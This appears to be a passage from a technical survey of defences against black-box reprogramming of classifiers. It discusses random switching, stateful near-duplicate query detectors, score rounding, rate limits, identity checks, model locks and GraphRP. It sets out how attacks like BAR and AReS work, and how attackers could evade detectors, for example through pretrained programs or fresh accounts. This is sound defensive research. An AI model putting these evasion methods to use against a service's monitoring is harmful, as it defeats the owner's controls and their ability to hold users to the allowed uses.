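That CIFAR-10 test comes from *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the first defence shown to work against reprogramming. The defence divides a network into blocks and replaces each block with several versions that have the same structure but different weights. For every input, the network picks one version of each block at random. Two blocks with 30 versions each give 900 possible paths through the network, and a program that suits one path may not suit the others.

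To keep every path accurate, they train the versions of the first block separately and then freeze them. They train the versions of the second block while switching among the frozen versions of the first, so that each learns to work with any of them.

They tested the defence on a small CIFAR-10 classifier, reprogrammed to recognise handwritten digits. A simple frame worked poorly on this network, so they used a more flexible input transformation, which reached 95.07 per cent accuracy on the digits when the model was unprotected. Random switching lowered this accuracy substantially, and by more than the other defences they tried. The classifier's accuracy on its original task fell only from 79.17 to 78.69 per cent.

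Each query takes little extra computation because only one path is active. But the owner has to store 30 versions of each block, and training takes 60 runs instead of one. That is manageable for a small classifier but could be very expensive for a large commercial model.

The test covered only white-box reprogramming. Switching might work even better against BAR, which relies on tiny differences between losses, but no one seems to have tested this. In the two-parameter example used earlier, a change in the program lowered the loss from 0.700 to 0.698. If switching alone typically moved the loss by 0.05, it would hide that change, and it would take about 2,500 repeated measurements to average the noise down to 0.001. Honest customers would also notice the switching, because the same picture could get different scores on different days.

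### Looking for nearly identical queries

BAR's repeated measurements also make it easier to detect. With q = 55, it sends each training picture 56 times in every pass, with a slightly different program each time, which an ordinary customer has little reason to do. Zheng and colleagues therefore adapted a detector that other researchers had designed for adversarial examples. The detector is called stateful because it remembers earlier queries.

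1. Encode the query. A small neural network, the encoder, turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers.
2. Measure the distances. The detector compares this list with those of the account's earlier queries and finds the 50 nearest.
3. Check the average. If the average distance to those 50 is below a threshold, the detector flags the query and the service blocks the account.
4. Otherwise, store the list and wait for the next query.

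The encoder learns from pairs of ImageNet photographs. If D is the distance between the two lists, the loss is ½D² when the photographs are of the same class and ½ · max(0, 1 − D)² when they are not. At a distance of 0.4, the loss is 0.08 for a same-class pair and 0.18 for a different-class pair. Training reduces the loss by moving the lists of a same-class pair closer together and those of a different-class pair apart, until their distance reaches 1.

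Zheng and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary ImageNet photographs. If a customer sent these in random order, the detector would wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of them.

In one test, the attacker sent 134,400 queries while reprogramming AlexNet to grade diabetic eye disease, and the detector flagged 2,266 of them. The detector cannot flag anything until it has stored 50 queries, and Zheng and colleagues cleared its memory after each detection, as if the attacker had opened a new account. It could therefore flag at most one query in 51, or about 2,635, and it reached 86 per cent of that maximum.

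The attacker would have lost an account every 59 queries on average, and one picture takes 56 queries. Updating the program once, on a batch of 24 pictures, takes 1,344 queries and would use up about 23 accounts.

### Starting from a program for another model

An attacker can make fewer queries by first training a program on a free model, where exact gradients are available, and then adjusting it on the black-box model. The table compares this approach with training from scratch. Each detection in the table represents one blocked account.

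| Task | Hidden model | Program first trained on | q | Queries | Detections | Share of maximum (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | AlexNet | – | 55 | 134,400 | 2,266 | 86 | 79.3 |
| Retinopathy | AlexNet | ResNet 50 | 5 | 14,400 | 208 | 74 | 80.0 |
| Retinopathy | ResNet 50 | – | 55 | 134,400 | 2,237 | 85 | 78.2 |
| Retinopathy | ResNet 50 | AlexNet | 5 | 14,400 | 193 | 68 | 77.6 |
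| Skin lesions | AlexNet | – | 65 | 51,480 | 980 | 97 | 79.7 |
| Skin lesions | AlexNet | ResNet 50 | 5 | 4,680 | 78 | 85 | 78.7 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet 50 | – | 65 | 51,480 | 973 | 96 | 79.1 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet 50 | AlexNet | 5 | 4,680 | 73 | 80 | 75.9 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the detector is less effective in this case but still works. The percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because the number of accounts matters more to the attacker, and that number fell by more than 90 per cent in all four comparisons. On AlexNet, the retinopathy program even became slightly more accurate.

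An attacker with a good program for a free model has little reason to continue, though. In three of the four cases with q = 5, the program was more accurate on the free model than on the hidden one after all the queries. With q = 10, it was more accurate on the hidden model in three cases, but by at most two points.

### Gaps in the evidence for the detector

Ten passes of training should take 1.7 million queries for retinopathy and 5.1 million for skin lesions, but the published counts are far lower. Each equals the number of test pictures times (q + 1), which is 2,400 × 56 = 134,400 for retinopathy and 780 × 66 = 51,480 for skin lesions. Zheng and colleagues do not explain this. They may have generated a separate set of queries from the test pictures for the detector, or used the wrong number in the calculation.

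If the detector kept flagging queries at the same rate throughout training, the attacker would need about 28,000 accounts for retinopathy and 98,000 for skin lesions, so the defence could be stronger than the published counts suggest. But it is unclear which part of the attack the detector examined, and the similarity of the queries may change as the program develops.

The experiments also gave the detector unlimited memory. At four bytes per number, each query takes up about a kilobyte, so a service that received a billion queries would have to store and search about a terabyte. Zheng and colleagues did not test the detector with a shorter history.

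Another weakness is the encoder, which was only 63 to 64 per cent accurate on pairs of photographs. That may matter little for detecting BAR, because almost any encoder will give nearly identical pictures similar lists of numbers. It matters more for honest customers. The detector might flag an eye clinic that sends thousands of retina photographs, because an encoder trained on animals and household objects could give them all similar lists too. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold using varied photographs and did not report how often the detector flags medical pictures without a program.

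Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is high if one alarm closes an account. If the errors were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 ordinary pictures would have a 63 per cent chance of being blocked. To avoid this, a service would need to wait for several alarms or have someone review them, and either would give an attacker more queries per account.

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested Blacklight, another detector that looks for similar queries, on a mixture of attacks, varied photographs and stills from fixed cameras. On ImageNet, its false-alarm rate averaged 42 per cent, mostly because of the stills. Their own detector also looks for a pattern over time in the model's scores, since an attacker, unlike a camera, chooses each query based on earlier answers. This reduced the false-alarm rate to 6 per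 cent.

Lee and colleagues tested attacks that search for adversarial examples, so their results may not carry over to reprogramming. Within a batch, BAR tries random changes to a single program, and the scores may show no clear pattern until BAR updates the program.

Zheng and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to avoid it. Later research on adversarial examples found that such attackers can get past several detectors of this kind, although Lee and colleagues report that theirs withstood the adaptive attacks they tried.

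### Methods that send each picture once

Detectors of this kind look for near-duplicate queries, but AReS and the one-pass method of Li, Ansari and colleagues don't produce them. In the GPT-4o test by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, OpenAI would have seen a customer classify 160 different satellite pictures and then stop. Random switching would probably do little against either method, because neither compares repeated measurements of the same picture.

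BlackVIP should be as easy to detect as BAR, since it also sends many altered copies of each picture during training, but Zheng and colleagues tested only BAR. After training, both methods send each new picture once. A detector might still group these pictures together, because they all carry a program and BAR's frame is identical every time, but Zheng and colleagues did not test a finished program in normal use.

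The detector is therefore most useful against BAR and BlackVIP, the methods that bring the owner the most money.

### Giving customers less information

A service can also return less detailed answers, for example by rounding its scores. This can hide the small changes that BAR measures, while hardly affecting most customers. Rounding may be one reason BAR and BlackVIP failed on GPT-4o, but no one seems to have tested it on its own.

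Returning only the top label would hinder BAR even more, and it removed the benefit of AReS in one test. But honest customers would lose useful scores. For example, a website that removes pictures with a score above 0.9 and sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a human moderator could no longer tell the two groups apart. A reprogrammer could still use a lookup table.

Hiding the scores does less to stop ordinary copying. In *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, Wen, Wang and Huang (2026) study models that classify graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. On MUTAG, a standard set of molecules, a copy trained on full scores was 76.5 per cent accurate, while one trained on only the top labels was 73.5 per cent accurate. However, the copier with only labels was allowed twice as many queries, which may have made up for some of the missing information.

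An owner can also add random noise to the scores, which slightly weakened ReproMIA in some tests. But noise can hurt honest customers as much as attackers. On NCI1, another set of molecules, it lowered the copy's accuracy by 3.2 points and the original model's by 3.4.

### Limiting and checking customers

A limit on queries would slow some reprogramming methods much more than others. At 1,000 queries a day, BAR's best run on Custom Vision would take 11 days, and the ten million queries that BlackVIP made to LLaVA would take 27 years. AReS would finish its 160 queries on the first day. The limit would also slow ordinary customers. An online shop would need 50 days to process 50,000 product photographs, and the service would earn less from all its large customers.

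Identity checks would make stateful detection more effective, because the detector stops an attacker only if new accounts are hard to get. If opening an account took five minutes, replacing 2,266 accounts would take about 189 hours. With verified identities, the owner could also recognise that the accounts belonged to one person and would know whom to hold responsible for a forbidden use. But honest customers would have to hand over personal or company documents, which could put off students and small laboratories. Someone who needs only a few hundred ordinary queries could still pass the identity check.

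The owner might instead reject pictures that look unusual. A brain scan surrounded by coloured noise is easy to tell from a holiday photograph. But Elsayed and colleagues also made programs that were almost invisible, though less accurate, so a check for obvious patterns would not catch all of them. Zheng and colleagues add that even ordinary adversarial examples have proved difficult to detect by checking single queries.

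A stricter check could reject any input unlike the model's original training data, whether or not it contains a program. A photo service could refuse all brain scans, which would stop AReS from using them. But the check would also turn away honest customers with drawings, microscope images or other unusual pictures that the model might classify well enough. A narrow service, such as one that grades only skin lesions, could apply this rule more easily than a general service.

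### Locking the model with a key

Other researchers protect a model with an access key, so that it works only for authorised users. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a method in which the key is a small set of the model's most important weights. The owner sets these weights to zero before distributing the model, and authorised users restore them. Without the key, the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 1.02 per cent, about the same as guessing among 100 classes.

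In tests of earlier locks, the key often stopped working after the owner updated the model, and updated models were up to 87 per cent accurate without their keys. AdaLoc avoids this by updating only the weights in the key, so the rest of the model stays locked.

These keys protect a model if its weights are stolen or leaked. They do not stop black-box reprogramming, because a service has to unlock its model to answer customers' queries, including any that contain a program.

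*ModelLock* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) puts the key in the input instead. The method uses an image-editing model to change 95 per cent of the training pictures (for example, with the instruction "with oil pastel") and keeps their correct labels. It leaves the other pictures unedited but gives them a wrong label. The finished model works on pictures edited in the same way and fails on normal ones. Locking cut accuracy on normal pictures from 93.94 to 5.72 per cent, averaged over the paper's classification tests.

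Gao and colleagues also designed their lock mainly for stolen models, although they argue that it makes copying through queries harder. On a public service, someone would have to run the image editor on every picture. If the service ran the editor automatically, it would unlock the model for reprogrammers too. If customers ran it, each would need the key and enough computing power, and any of them could use the key for reprogramming.

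### Reprogramming as a defence

Wen and colleagues turn reprogramming around and use it to protect a model. Their method, GraphRP, makes a graph classifier give misleading answers to people who try to copy it. The original weights stay fixed, and the owner learns a small change to the numbers inside each layer. If H is the layer's normal output, the new output is

H + α · λ · tanh(δ)

Here δ is the learned pattern, λ limits its size, and α is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate should stay near 0 for graphs like those in the owner's training data and rise towards 1 for unfamiliar ones. It is calculated as

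α = 1/(1 + e^(−γ(d − τ)))

where d measures how far the new graph's structure is from the nearest of five typical structures in the training data. The threshold τ is learned, and γ, set to 10, controls how sharply the gate opens. If τ were 0.5, a graph at d = 0.1 would have a gate of 0.02 and get an almost normal answer. At d = 0.9, the gate would be 0.98 and the pattern would apply at nearly full strength.

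The pattern is trained mainly to keep answers correct for the owner's kind of data and to push answers for unfamiliar graphs away from those of the original model. Someone who tries to copy the model without the owner's data then learns from distorted answers.

On MUTAG, GraphRP reduced the accuracy of one type of copy from 76.5 to 60.3 per cent, while the best earlier defence reduced it to 71.2. Another type of copy was still 78.2 per cent accurate, down from 93.4. The gate wrongly treated fewer than 6 per cent of honest queries as suspicious, and answering took 7.9 per cent longer. On NCI1, the model's accuracy for honest users fell by 2.9 points, from 84.5 to 81.6 per cent, although Wen and colleagues write that these users lose less than 2 per cent.

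Their results for a copier who knows about the defence are inconsistent. In one table, the copy is 61.5 per cent accurate on MUTAG, slightly better than without that knowledge, while in another it is 52.2 or 57.3 per cent accurate, which is worse. They also prove a lower limit on the copy's loss, but the limit shrinks as the copier's graphs become more different from the owner's. If the two sets of graphs had nothing in common, the limit would fall below zero and guarantee nothing, although the gate should then be fully open.

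GraphRP, a defence against copying, has not been tested against reprogramming and may not prevent it. A copier needs answers that are correct for the original task, while a reprogrammer only needs answers that differ consistently between the new classes, because the label mapping can give them any meaning. GraphRP gives the same graph the same distorted answer every time, so the distorted answers might still contain enough information to reprogram the model.
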